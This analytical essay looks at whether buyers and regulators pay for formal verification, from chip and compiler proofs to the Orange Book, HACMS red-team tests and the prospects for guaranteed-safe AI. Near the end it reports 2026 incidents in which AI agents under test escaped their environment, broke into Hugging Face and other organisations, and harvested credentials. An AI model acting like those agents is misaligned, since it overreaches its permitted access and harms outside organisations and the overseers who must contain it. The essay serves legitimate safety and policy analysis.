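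Curve, another exchange, became a customer after a loss of its own. In July 2023, attackers used a compiler bug to take more than $60 million from Curve and other projects. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove* (Dina, 2026) reports that Charles Cooper, who had accidentally introduced the bug, later co-founded a company called Sequent, and that Curve is its first paying customer. Sequent uses an AI to search for proofs and a separate checker, which uses no AI, to accept or reject them, as in Dalrymple's gatekeeper. For one type of pool, Sequent has proved that no sequence of actions lets a user take more than a set amount from depositors.

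### Chips and compilers

Intel also learned from a large loss. In 1994, users found that its Pentium chips divided some numbers wrongly, and replacing them cost $475 million. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a mathematical mistake had left 16 entries out of a lookup table, and five of them caused wrong answers. Intel went on to verify the arithmetic in most of its processors, which caught several bugs in the Pentium 4 that could have led to a similar incident, according to the blog post *The Pentium FDIV bug and recall*.

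For years, Intel used formal verification on top of its usual testing, and the extra work was hard to justify. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues explain in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that thorough testing finds most of the bugs and gets most of the credit. Adding a little formal verification then finds nothing new, and even a lot of it finds only a few more bugs. Managers therefore paid for it only where a missed bug would be very visible and very expensive.

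For the Core i7, the engineers went further and replaced most testing of the large component that carries out calculations with proof. The work took about twenty person-years, with a team about the size of a normal testing team or slightly bigger. Three bugs reached the manufactured chip, the fewest for any component of its kind. The proofs also missed two bugs that other tests caught before manufacture. Of these five bugs, three were missed because the specifications were wrong and two because the engineers had not finished the relevant proofs in time.

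Intel's use of proof to check a chip is the best evidence that proof can compete commercially. No regulator asked for it, and it cost roughly as much as the testing it replaced. But Intel already had ten years of experience and reusable code, and written manuals described what most of the chip's instructions should do.

The rest of the chip industry has moved more slowly. Siemens (2019) found that the use of formal property checking had grown by 5.4% a year since 2012, or about 37% over six years. Use of automated formal tools grew by 9.2% a year, or about 70% in total. Over a longer period, chips became harder to get right. Wilson Research Group's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) found that only 14% of projects produced a working chip at the first attempt in 2024, and Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that the rate was still falling. Checking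 of all kinds now takes about half of project time. Chip makers spend heavily on finding mistakes, but proof is only one of the methods they pay for.

The German company AbsInt has sold the verified compiler CompCert since 2014. It quotes a price to each customer individually, so outsiders can't tell how much more buyers pay than for an ordinary compiler. The engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen used CompCert in a nuclear energy project and calculated that the processor load was about 28% lower than with its conventional compiler, according to a customer statement in AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation for ARM*. CompCert's code ran slower than GCC's in Leroy's tests, but a likely explanation for MTU's result is that makers of safety-critical software often switch off an ordinary compiler's optimisations because they don't trust them. CompCert's proof let MTU use optimisations safely, which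 improved performance.

Proof also saves CompCert's customers some testing. The compiler has been through qualification for a flight computer on ATR's regional aircraft, and Aerospace Innovations' *Successful Qualification of CompCert for the Multi Function Computer New Generation* says that proofs about the source code can replace some tests of the finished program. These sales are only partly voluntary, because regulators demand evidence of safety. They don't insist on CompCert, but it makes some of that evidence cheaper to produce.

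### Selling proofs written by AI

Several companies sell or plan to sell AI-written proofs, but most of the money they have announced comes from investors. Harmonic, which investors valued at $1.45 billion in November 2025, charges by usage for an AI that can verify software and chip designs. KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* mentions one user, the American fusion laboratory DIII-D, which said the AI had rebuilt part of its reactor-control software in four hours. A newer company, &Truth, raised $70 million in October 2026 to build tools that produce proofs for others to inspect (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*).

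The supply of verified software is growing quickly. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. That was research, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have paid for the proofs. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) reports some signs of demand, with formal methods becoming more common in audits as AI gets better at them. But Least Authority is a security firm that sells audits, so it has an interest in reporting demand.

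Companies that sell ordinary testing are doing well too. Blacksmith, a code-testing company, was valued at $1 billion in October 2026, nearly double its valuation two months earlier. *AI code-testing startup Blacksmith hits $1 billion valuation as AI-written code surges* (Nolan, 2026) attributes this to AI tools producing more code than companies' testing systems can handle. Ammann sees the same increase in code as a reason to invest in proof, but so far it has also greatly benefited companies that sell testing.

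### ARIA's application projects

ARIA's projects came closest to testing demand for guaranteed-safe AI itself. One, at the University of Oxford, dealt with groups of AI agents that would coordinate batteries and other small devices on the electricity grid. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, grid operators were not adopting this kind of AI because it lacked safety guarantees. This is the closed market that Dalrymple had in mind. But the claim comes from researchers funded to fix the problem, so it is weaker evidence than a purchase order from a grid operator would be.

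The start-up HASH led another project, on medicine supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the business and built mathematical models of how supplies move. ARIA says HASH is working with industrial partners to build and test products, but doesn't name the partners or mention a deployment.

The failure to reach deployment is weak evidence about demand, because ARIA cancelled the second phase of these projects before customers could decide whether to buy. ARIA's reason for cancelling gives more reason to doubt that buyers will pay for trust. The agency had hoped to offer industry a safer way to use powerful AI than an ordinary chat service. It had assumed that the riskiest AI might not be openly available, but concluded that this was wrong. A customer who can already rent a very capable model has less reason to wait for a guaranteed one. ARIA now invites proposals for security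 software with machine-checked proofs and promises to help teams towards real-world use, but for now the British government is the buyer.

### Markets that opened without proof

Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, though passengers have no proof that the software is safe. The company relies on its safety record instead. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

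Despite that record, California banned the cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. After several had driven into construction zones, the state's regulator called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city.

An average over hundreds of millions of miles can hide a weakness in rare conditions. Suppose one mile in a thousand passes a closed lane (an invented figure). Waymo's record would then include 270,000 such miles. Even if it showed no failures on them, we could be 95% sure only that the failure rate on such miles was below one in 90,000. A proof would cover those miles, but only if the world model included cones, closed lanes and police cars blocking traffic.

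The ban also shows why regulators can accept statistical evidence of safety. California was able to close the freeways to Waymo while leaving the city streets open, and the company says nobody was hurt in the incidents. Regulators can tolerate failures and learn from them when the failures are small, visible and reversible.

Utah is taking a similar approach to medicine. In October 2026, a pilot began in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. One hundred prescriptions without a serious error would show with 95% confidence only that the serious error rate is below about 3%, and 500 would lower this to 0.6%. That standard would be far too weak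 for a power grid, but it may be reasonable here because the AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. The list limits what the AI can do, much as a safety specification would, and ordinary software can enforce it.

### What insurers and courts reward

Insurers could create demand for proof by charging less to cover verified systems. Patriquin reported that major insurers had so far balked at covering AI losses at all. It is unclear whether any of them would charge less for formally verified AI than for well-tested AI, and such a discount would be hard to calculate.

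Suppose an insurer covers a loss of £100 million and puts the chance of it at 1% a year, so it expects to pay an average of £1 million a year. If a proof rules out failures that account for 60% of the risk, the expected cost falls to £400,000. But the insurer has to know that the figure is 60%. At Balancer, Certora had ruled out some failures, and the loss came from one it hadn't considered. An insurer would need claims from many verified systems to learn how often this happens, whereas for driverless cars it can count crashes. Insurers are therefore more likely to reward a good safety record before they reward a proof, at least where failures are common enough to count.

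Courts have a general test for negligence that could favour proof. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the probability, P is replaced by the reduction. Suppose a proof would halve a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million accident, saving an average of $2.5 million a year. By this test, a developer would be negligent if it refused to spend $2 million a year on the proof, but not if it refused to spend $5 million.

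As AI makes proofs cheaper, more developers could be negligent for not using them, without any change in the law. Showing that competitors didn't use proofs either would not be a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though most of the trade had none. However, the victim would still have to show that a proof would have prevented the accident, which means identifying a specification that the developer could have written beforehand. That would be very difficult if the harm came from a chatbot's bad answer.

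### Whether general AI services are like this

Aave, Curve and Intel could state what their systems should do in a few rules or find it in a manual, and they stood to lose their own money or their customers if the systems broke those rules. A good record is much less reassuring on a blockchain, because attackers look for a case that nobody has tried. But a company can have reason to pay for verification even without an attacker. Intel had millions of chips in customers' computers and no cheap way to repair them, so it couldn't afford to learn from failures either.

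General AI services have many attackers, but they mostly lack the other conditions. Nobody can write a specification for good advice. When an answer does harm, the user or a third party often bears the loss. The developer can also change the model the next day. On this evidence, chatbot companies are unlikely to buy proofs about their models' answers voluntarily.

AI developers and their customers may well buy proofs about the software around the models. A company that lets an AI agent pay its invoices has a clear rule to enforce, money to lose and fraudsters to worry about. It might pay for a proof that the agent can never spend more than £10,000 a day, even if someone persuades it to try.

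## What happened when governments demanded high assurance

Few companies will pay for a proof that mainly protects other people, so governments have sometimes demanded one, with mixed results. Proof became an established way to build signalling software for driverless trains and an accepted substitute for some aircraft tests. But the two most ambitious schemes, both in computer security, produced very few products with proofs.

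### The Orange Book

In 1981, the US Department of Defense set up a centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA) to encourage manufacturers to build secure computers that anyone could buy. The centre would evaluate products free of charge and publish a list of those that passed. Its grading rules came out in 1983 and became a military standard in 1985. Most people called them the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover.

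The book had seven classes, which from lowest to highest were D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. In the C classes, users decided who could open their files. From B1 upwards, the system also had to enforce military secrecy levels, so a program handling secret data couldn't write to a file that people with a lower clearance could read. For A1, the developers had to write a formal model of these rules and a formal specification of the system, then use an approved proof tool to show that the specification conformed to the model.

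A1 required no proof about the code. Early drafts had a class A2 that did, but the drafters removed it in January 1983 because it was beyond the state of the art, according to *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* by Schaefer, who was the centre's chief scientist at the time. On one early project, specialists verified two to six lines of code a day. At four lines a day, a 50,000-line program would have taken one specialist about 57 years.

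Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built theorem provers, called the compromise a travesty of mathematical proof because nobody had shown that the running program matched the design. Peter Neumann, a security researcher, replied that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong. He also thought that by the time anyone had proved a whole system correct, its manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead.

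Even a proof about a design could prove the wrong property. In 1985, John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z" that answers every request by moving all users and files to the lowest secrecy level. He argued that it still satisfied the central theorem of the standard security model. Other researchers disputed this.

The yearly figures that Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, gives for 1984 to 1998 add up to 76 evaluations, some of them of new versions of the same product:

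| Class | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| A1 | 4 |
| B3 | 5 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B1 | 28 |
| C2 | 32 |
| C1 | 1 |

The centre had expected manufacturers to start at C2 and work their way up. Most stayed near the bottom.

### The few systems that aimed for A1

Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure communications processor, was the first product to reach A1, in 1985. The proof tools were slow and couldn't fully process a complex specification, so engineers did much of the analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original machines and never broke even. When it moved the system to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at most 5% to the market it could reach with B3. Honeywell did no more formal work and aimed for B3.

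Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, reached A1 in 1991. Its developers had started in 1984, and the evaluation took five years. They typically had to write and prove each specification about three times before it had the right amount of detail.

Digital Equipment came close with a security kernel for its VAX computers. The company had the idea in 1981, had a working prototype in 1984 and began full trials with outside users in late 1989. The kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements. Its developers never finished the formal specification, but they were confident that the system could earn an A1 rating.

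Digital cancelled it in 1990, after Steve Lipner, the manager responsible, concluded that too few customers would buy it. The hardware it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer VAX machines. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, which potential users wanted. The product let many people share one large computer, but customers had largely moved to individual workstations. Export controls would probably have blocked many foreign sales, even to NATO allies. Years later, Lipner told the RSA Conference, a security industry event, that "nobody wanted a system that secure", according to Infosecurity Magazine.

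None of these problems was a failed proof, and proof was not the largest expense. The best records come from LOCK, another system that aimed for A1. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, puts the work on its security-critical core at 211,000 hours, or more than 100 person-years. The tasks that A1 added, such as formal specification and proof, raised the development cost of the security-critical software by about 58%. By comparison, seL4's proof took about nine times as much work as the program, though the seL4 team proved the code as well as the design.

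LOCK's developers finished their proofs and shipped a product, but they never completed the A1 evaluation. The software was hard to move to newer hardware, and the NSA didn't want to pay for the work again. Smith thinks the agency instead put its effort into SELinux, a set of security controls for an ordinary operating system, and "flushed formal assurance down the toilet".

### Why evaluations took years

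Most of the delay Schaefer describes came from arguments about what the rules meant. The people who wrote the rules had worked together since the 1970s and thought the wording was clear, but when evaluators asked them to explain a term, the writers often disagreed with one another. The centre therefore began to issue official interpretations, each of which took weeks, months or even years. A manufacturer might have to choose between two designs while it waited, and a wrong guess was very expensive to correct.

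The interpretations tended to add requirements, which people at the centre called "criteria creep". Lipner quotes an evaluator who wrote in 1988 that "security relevant" meant "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also asked for design documents that manufacturers didn't normally keep. Some companies hired contractors to write these documents, which their own engineers never used.

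Even IBM's RACF, a mainframe add-on that the drafters had used as an example of class C2, fell short of that class and received the only C1 rating the centre ever gave. Schaefer says this was because IBM let customers switch off the audit log to improve performance. Lipner remembers a different reason, that RACF didn't stop a new file from containing data left over from a deleted one.

By the time a product passed, customers could usually buy a version several releases newer. The centre eventually found a quicker way to approve updates in the lower classes, but while Schaefer was there it never agreed on one for B2 and above. Some manufacturers gave up because their hardware became obsolete during the evaluation.

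### What buyers did

The Orange Book bound parts of the US government, but no manufacturer needed a rating to sell a computer. Even the government's demand was unreliable. Officials put strict security requirements into requests for bids and then waived them. When the US Air Force asked for a B2 system, the procurement officer refused because Multics was the only product listed at that level, which made the requirement anticompetitive. Other customers demanded A1 where B1 would have been enough. Schaefer could not persuade the centre's own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use the products on its list.

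The products were also awkward to use. Someone logged in at top secret had to log out and log in again at secret to answer a secret email. Commercial customers had little use for secrecy levels and cared more about stopping people from altering their records. TPEP's *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions* explains that a 1987 law prohibited the centre from trying to address commercial needs directly. Schneier (2001), in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, also blames the expense of testing, which only a few laboratories controlled.

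A weaker demand worked much better. In 1987, the government told agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Most large manufacturers had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and soon government customers could hardly buy one that hadn't been evaluated. Lipner credits the programme with making manufacturers more aware of security, but he thinks it did more harm than good. In his view, the government was too small a market to change how companies built their products.

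### The Common Criteria and EAL7

Other countries wrote their own rules, so manufacturers had to put one product through several evaluations. The Common Criteria replaced both the American and European schemes from 1999. They grade products from EAL1 to EAL7 (evaluation assurance levels), and EAL7 requires a formally verified design. They also separated the grade from the list of features, so a very simple product can aim for the top grade. Under the American scheme, an A1 product had to include every feature of the lower classes, which made it large and hard to prove correct.

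The testing laboratory jtsec counted 364 products certified in 2019, with 27 at EAL6 and none at EAL7. Another 135 had certificates with no grade because evaluators had checked them against a standard list of requirements for their type of product.

The products that do reach EAL7 are unusual. Arbit sells a data diode, a device that lets data pass from one network to another but never back, and its hardware is certified at EAL7+. The device is close to ideal for this kind of certification because it enforces one unchanging rule. ProvenRun, which sells a formally proved operating system for small devices, announced an EAL7 certificate and described it as the first for a system of its kind. It is now seeking the lower EAL5+ grade for that operating system running on ProvenRun's own hardware, which suggests that its customers don't insist on the top grade.

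One reason to stop at a lower grade is that the higher ones count for little abroad. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, member countries recognise one another's certificates only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 for products that meet a jointly written set of requirements. A company could spend years earning an EAL7 certificate that a foreign government would recognise only as EAL2.

The main sponsors also lost faith in detailed evaluation. In the late 1990s, people looking for security holes showed that evaluated products held up no better than others. In 2014, the American branch of the scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost and that it would test specific features instead. This is a serious point against compulsory certification in general, but weak evidence against proof, because hardly any of the disappointing products had proofs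 about their behavior.

Smart cards are the main exception. Chips, smart cards and related devices make up 32.8% of all certificates, the largest category in *Common Criteria*, sec-certs' collection of statistics on the scheme. Makers of card chips commonly aim for EAL5 or EAL6, and EAL6 requires a formal model of the security policy. A card chip does a few fixed jobs, and its maker can't easily repair a flaw once millions of people carry the chip. Banks and governments often require a certificate before they buy. A separate European agreement has recognised the higher grades for smart cards, so the extra work counts in more than one country.

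Card terminals in shops show how easily a certificate can mislead. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, 2012) describes a terminal that its maker advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. An attacker could cut a small hole in the case and use a paper clip to tap the line that carried PINs. The researchers asked for the certification report but were refused a copy, and they could not determine which laboratory had done the evaluation. Anyone can check a proof certificate if it is public, but buyers under a regime like this one have to take the label on trust.

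### Britain's Defence Standard 00-55

In April 1991, Britain's Ministry of Defence went further than the Orange Book in one respect when it issued Interim Defence Standard 00-55, which covered safety-critical software in the equipment it bought. Developers had to specify this software in a formal notation and support its design and code with formal proofs or, in some cases, less detailed arguments. Contractors objected that too few engineers had the training and that the tools weren't ready.

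At least one project met the standard in full. The software company Praxis wrote a system that shows a ship's crew whether conditions are safe for a helicopter to land. Its engineers wrote roughly 150 proofs about the specification and design and checked about 9,000 smaller statements about the code. They reported that proofs about the specification were a more efficient way to find faults than any stage of testing. They also believed they were the first to complete a project under the 1991 rules, several years after the ministry issued them.

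The ministry softened the standard in 1997 and withdrew it in the mid-2000s. It asked instead for a safety case, a structured argument in which proof was only one possible kind of evidence. The Praxis project suggests that the original demand could be met. The problem was probably that the ministry both judged the equipment and needed it. A defence ministry that refuses late equipment has to manage without it, so it has a strong reason to be flexible.

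### Trains, aircraft and a nuclear plant

Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in 1998 without drivers. The supplier, Matra Transport, wrote the safety-critical software using the B method. In this method, engineers start with an abstract specification, such as a rule that keeps trains a safe distance apart, and rewrite it in stages until a tool can translate it into ordinary code. Each stage generates statements they must prove to show that the new version still satisfies the old one.

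Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the method, later reported that the software for line 14 had about 86,000 lines of generated code and 27,800 statements to prove. A computer proved about 92% of the statements automatically, and people helped with the other 2,250 or so, which took about seven person-months. Matra relied on the proofs instead of testing the individual parts of the proved program. Suppliers have since used the method for other driverless lines.

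An airliner needs regulators' approval before it can carry passengers, but they don't require mathematical proof that its software is correct. The usual way to satisfy them about the software is to follow a standard called DO-178C. Its most demanding level, for software whose failure could cause a crash, requires tests showing that every condition in every decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are down and the throttle is idle, the engineers must show that changing either condition alone changes the result. A program with thousands of decisions needs a lot of testing.

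DO-333, a 2011 supplement, sets out when a developer may use proof in place of some of these tests and reviews. The method must never report that a property holds when it doesn't, and the developer has to justify every assumption. Some tests on the real hardware are still required. Airbus had already replaced tests of individual units with proofs for part of the A380's software under the previous version of the standard. It had a commercial reason to do so, since it would otherwise have had to pay for the tests.

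Canada's Darlington nuclear plant shows the drawbacks of leaving verification until after software is written. Its operator, Ontario Hydro, used software to control the emergency shutdown systems, and in the late 1980s the nuclear regulator wasn't satisfied that the software was safe. At the suggestion of the computer scientist David Parnas, one team wrote the requirements as mathematical tables, another derived tables from the code, and a third compared the two. They worked largely by hand, so this was a very rigorous inspection rather than a machine-checked proof.

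Meanwhile, the first reactor was ready to run. Each of Darlington's reactors can supply about 880 megawatts. At an illustrative price of 4 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, an idle month costs about C$26 million in lost electricity. The regulator still refused to accept the software until the inspection was finished. It then accepted it for the time being but wanted a version that would be easier to maintain, and Ontario Hydro spent much of the 1990s producing one.

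### What the lasting regimes had in common

| Regime | What developers had to show | Who had to comply | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, class A1 | Proof about the design | Only suppliers whose customers insisted | Four evaluations in 15 years |
| Common Criteria, EAL7 | Proof about the design | Only suppliers whose customers insisted | Very few certificates, for small products |
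| Defence Standard 00-55 | Formal specification, with proof or rigorous argument | Suppliers of safety-critical military software | Softened after six years, later withdrawn |
| Smart cards | Usually EAL5 or EAL6 | In practice, most suppliers to banks and governments | Largest group of certificates |
| Paris Metro line 14 | Proof from specification to generated code | One supplier | In service since 1998 |
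| Aircraft software | Evidence for each safety objective, with proof optional | Anyone seeking approval for an airliner | Airbus replaced some tests with proofs |
| Darlington | Mathematical comparison of code and requirements | One operator | Licensed after a costly delay |

Line 14 benefited more from stability than from small size. Its proved software was probably larger than the VAX kernel, and its engineers proved the code as well as the design. A metro line runs the same trains on the same track for decades, so its operator could spread the cost of a proof over many years, whereas VAX customers wanted a new machine every few years.

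A regulator's power to refuse approval also mattered, provided that buyers couldn't choose a product that had skipped the process. Darlington's owner couldn't start the reactor with unapproved software, and an airline can't save money by buying an uncertified airliner. But a government office that found A1 systems slow and expensive could buy an ordinary computer instead.

The regimes that lasted also tended to let developers substitute proof for some testing. Matra skipped unit tests, and so did Airbus for the parts it had proved. In the Orange Book, by contrast, every class included all the requirements of the class below. An A1 developer had to do the formal work on top of everything B3 required, for a rating that Honeywell thought would bring in only 5% more business.

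### How far this carries over to general AI

General AI is very different from a metro line. Companies replace their leading models within months. If an evaluation took five years, as Blacker's did, and a company replaced its model every six months, the approved model would be ten generations old when it went on sale, and buyers with an alternative would not choose it.

Now that AI can write proofs in days, the formal part of an evaluation need not take years. But the Orange Book's longest delays came from disagreements over wording, and faster proofs would do little to prevent those. Regulators who began without an agreed specification for a chatbot could expect the same kind of arguments, and probably worse ones, because "harmful" is a broader term than "security relevant".

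A better plan is to certify only the part that stays the same. At Darlington, the shutdown system was separate from the computers that ran the reactor from day to day, and on line 14 Matra used the B method only for the safety-critical software. Dalrymple's gatekeeper has the same structure, so a regulator could approve the proof checker, the specification and the backup controller once, whatever AI the grid operator used. Only the world model would need new approval, whenever the grid changed significantly. That is much less work than approving every model, and it would be familiar to a railway or aviation regulator.

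This doesn't help with an AI that writes, advises and acts across the internet, because nobody can put a shutdown system between it and everything it might affect. The regulator would have to control the model itself. The American government's temporary withdrawal of two Anthropic models in 2026 suggests it has the power to do so. Using that power for years would be harder than refusing a licence for a new reactor, because a rule against unproved chatbots would take away something people already use, whereas Ontario's customers could get electricity from existing plants while they waited.

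Unapproved rivals would remain available too, since people can download capable models and run them on their own computers. Regulators have much more control where AI operates licensed equipment. A company that needs a licence to run a power station would risk its whole business by secretly switching to an unapproved controller. However, there may be few approved suppliers at first. If only one company could meet the standard, officials might reject the standard as anticompetitive, as the Air Force's procurement officer did with B2.

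Credit for proof is the easiest condition for a government to create. The AI laws of 2026 require tests, risk assessments and reports, but none has rules like DO-333's for when a proof can replace some of that work. Suppose a grid regulator normally required a year of supervised trials before an AI could dispatch power. It could accept three months from an operator whose gatekeeper had a valid proof, as long as the proof covered the failures that the other nine months of trials were meant to find. The operator would gain nine months of fuel savings, which might well pay for the proof.

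## Whether a verified-only regime could withstand unrestricted AI

A verified-only regime would forbid anyone to use AI above some level of capability without formal guarantees, but regulators could not enforce it on a hostile government or a criminal with a downloaded model. Even if most governments and AI companies accepted the rule, a few might refuse or cheat. These defectors could attack the countries that kept the rule, or leave them alone and grow faster until they were richer and better armed than everyone else. One capable defector may be enough for an attack, but whether defectors could outgrow the rest depends on how much they start with and how fast they grow.

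### The plan to harden the world first

Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI would defend against attack by using it to write software without exploitable bugs, restrict DNA synthesisers to approved sequences, and put gatekeepers around power grids and other machinery. A rogue AI far cleverer than its victims might still achieve little, because their software would have no bugs for it to exploit. Dalrymple's plan for rivals depended on building this defence within 15 years, and ARIA now pursues it for its own sake.

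The best evidence that hardening can work comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme launched in 2012 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Ammann cites it as a precedent in the 2026 version of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI*. Kathleen Fisher, who formerly led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when ARIA announced its change of course.

### Four vehicles and a red team

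*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes engineers working on pairs of vehicles, one for open experiments and one closer to military use. The air team had a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots. The ground team had a research robot and a self-driving heavy truck, according to *SMACCM*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4.

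DARPA first gave a red team of professional hackers six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their documents and their source code. The hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the aircraft themselves.

The air team then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, partly in a new language that rules out memory errors. The new software had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The engineers proved that the quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that any valid message it receives eventually reaches the motor controller. After 16 months, the red team had another six weeks with the source code and design documents. It could attack only by radio and failed to get in.

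The next test was harder and more relevant to hardening a whole country. Hardly anyone can replace all the software in a real system, so the engineers added an ordinary Linux system running an unverified camera program. The seL4 kernel kept Linux in a separate compartment from the code that handled commands from the ground. DARPA gave the red team full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, so the attackers started from within the vehicle. In six weeks, they could neither get out of the compartment nor disturb the flight. They launched one attack while the quadcopter was in the air, which destroyed the camera program but didn't affect flying. Boeing set up its helicopter similarly, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

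In the last phase, the engineers added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the helicopter inside a set area. Fisher and colleagues report that neither a disloyal mechanic nor a camera with preinstalled malware could make the helicopter leave that area.

The red team was less satisfied. Its final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the engineers with unprecedented security against many important kinds of attack but adds that vulnerabilities remained. One aircraft could still violate its geofence because the specification didn't match what people intuitively wanted. The red team could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the engineers had modelled its braking badly. Communications had weaknesses too, since DARPA had excluded much of that subject from the programme. People who weren't experts in the tools could also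 think the guarantees were stronger than they were.

The compartments are the strongest result for the hardening plan, because they let a small amount of verified code protect a system full of unverified code. The braking failure is a warning about extending the plan from software to machinery, since a proof can't make up for a wrong world model. The test was also milder than an attack a rogue AI might attempt. DARPA assumed that the hardware was correct and ruled out physical attacks, and the human attackers had six weeks, whereas thousands of copies of AI agents could work for months.

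Attackers can use formal methods too. Draper Laboratory's partners at Oxford rebuilt a tool called FDR, which searches a model of a system for states that break a rule. On 64 rented machines, it checked a model with 1.2 trillion states in five hours. That model was a textbook algorithm, and the one attack on HACMS code that Draper mentions finding with FDR was already known from work by hand. But such a search could expose a defender's mistakes in specification.

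Verified software has spread slowly since then. DARPA says parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries now use the HACMS tools. Yet Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* shows that formal methods were still at the testing stage for a major military drone 13 years after HACMS began. AI can now write proofs much faster than the HACMS engineers could, but armies and utilities still take years to replace equipment.

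### ARIA's verified firewall

Power grids, water systems, radar and air traffic control once sent many of their signals over dedicated wires. Some of those connections now run over the internet, where more and more people can use AI to attack them. ARIA hopes to demonstrate a verified firewall that would secure such connections.

The most natural specification for such a firewall would, like the quadcopter's, allow only well-formed messages from an approved sender. That rule is short and rarely changes, so it suits formal verification. A water company could also install the firewall in front of old, buggy control software without verifying or replacing that software. ARIA also plans to publish its tools so that AI companies can train models to write formally verified code. Dalrymple expects a proof checker to be much harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests.

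However, a firewall can't distinguish an engineer from an attacker who has the engineer's credentials. If attackers take over the control room at one end of the connection, their commands will be well-formed and come from an approved sender.

### The break-ins of 2026

Several break-ins by AI agents in 2026 show how much of the danger comes from credentials and careless settings. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI didn't find out for a week, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset made one of its servers run the attackers' code. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal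 systems over a weekend.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked its own tests and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January.

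These agents were trying to do well in security tests, and Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation. An AI that wanted to cause harm would presumably choose its targets more carefully and try harder to hide.

A verified compartment around the program that reads datasets, like the one around the quadcopter's camera, might well have contained the attack on Hugging Face at the first step. But a proof that a login page works correctly doesn't stop somebody who guesses the password. A specification could forbid weak passwords, but people at millions of organisations that have never written a specification would have to think of that and of every similar weakness.

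### Attacks outside the model

A careful proof can also miss an attack if its model of the system leaves something out. In 2017, researchers at KU Leuven revealed KRACK, an attack on the security standard most Wi-Fi networks used. Others had proved both of the standard's core components secure years earlier. One is an exchange of four messages that gives a device and a router a shared key. The other uses that key to encrypt data, and is secure as long as a counter never repeats a value under the same key.

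The flaw came from how the two components worked together. If the device's last message went missing, the router resent its own previous message. The device then installed the same key again and reset the counter. An attacker could block the device's last message to make it encrypt two packets in exactly the same way. Anyone who knew the contents of one packet could then work out the other. Both proofs were valid, but they didn't cover the moment when the device installs the key, and more than a decade passed before anyone noticed the gap.

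Processors leak information in ways that few software proofs cover. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so a program can sometimes learn what another program has been doing by timing its own reads. Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, exploit the way processors guess which instructions come next and run them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache and can reveal secrets.

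seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that the kernel's proof of confidentiality does not cover timing channels. Researchers are trying to prove that seL4 can prevent such leaks. Sison (2026) writes that their work relies entirely on a new "hardware–software contract", an agreed description of what the hardware guarantees. On a processor that breaks the contract, the proof wouldn't apply.

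Proof is still useful. An attacker who has to search for gaps between two models has far fewer openings than one who can choose from thousands of ordinary bugs, and manufacturers fixed KRACK with software updates. But a very capable AI would look for these gaps and might use one before anyone else knew it existed. Defenders would still need monitoring, backups and ways to disconnect damaged systems.

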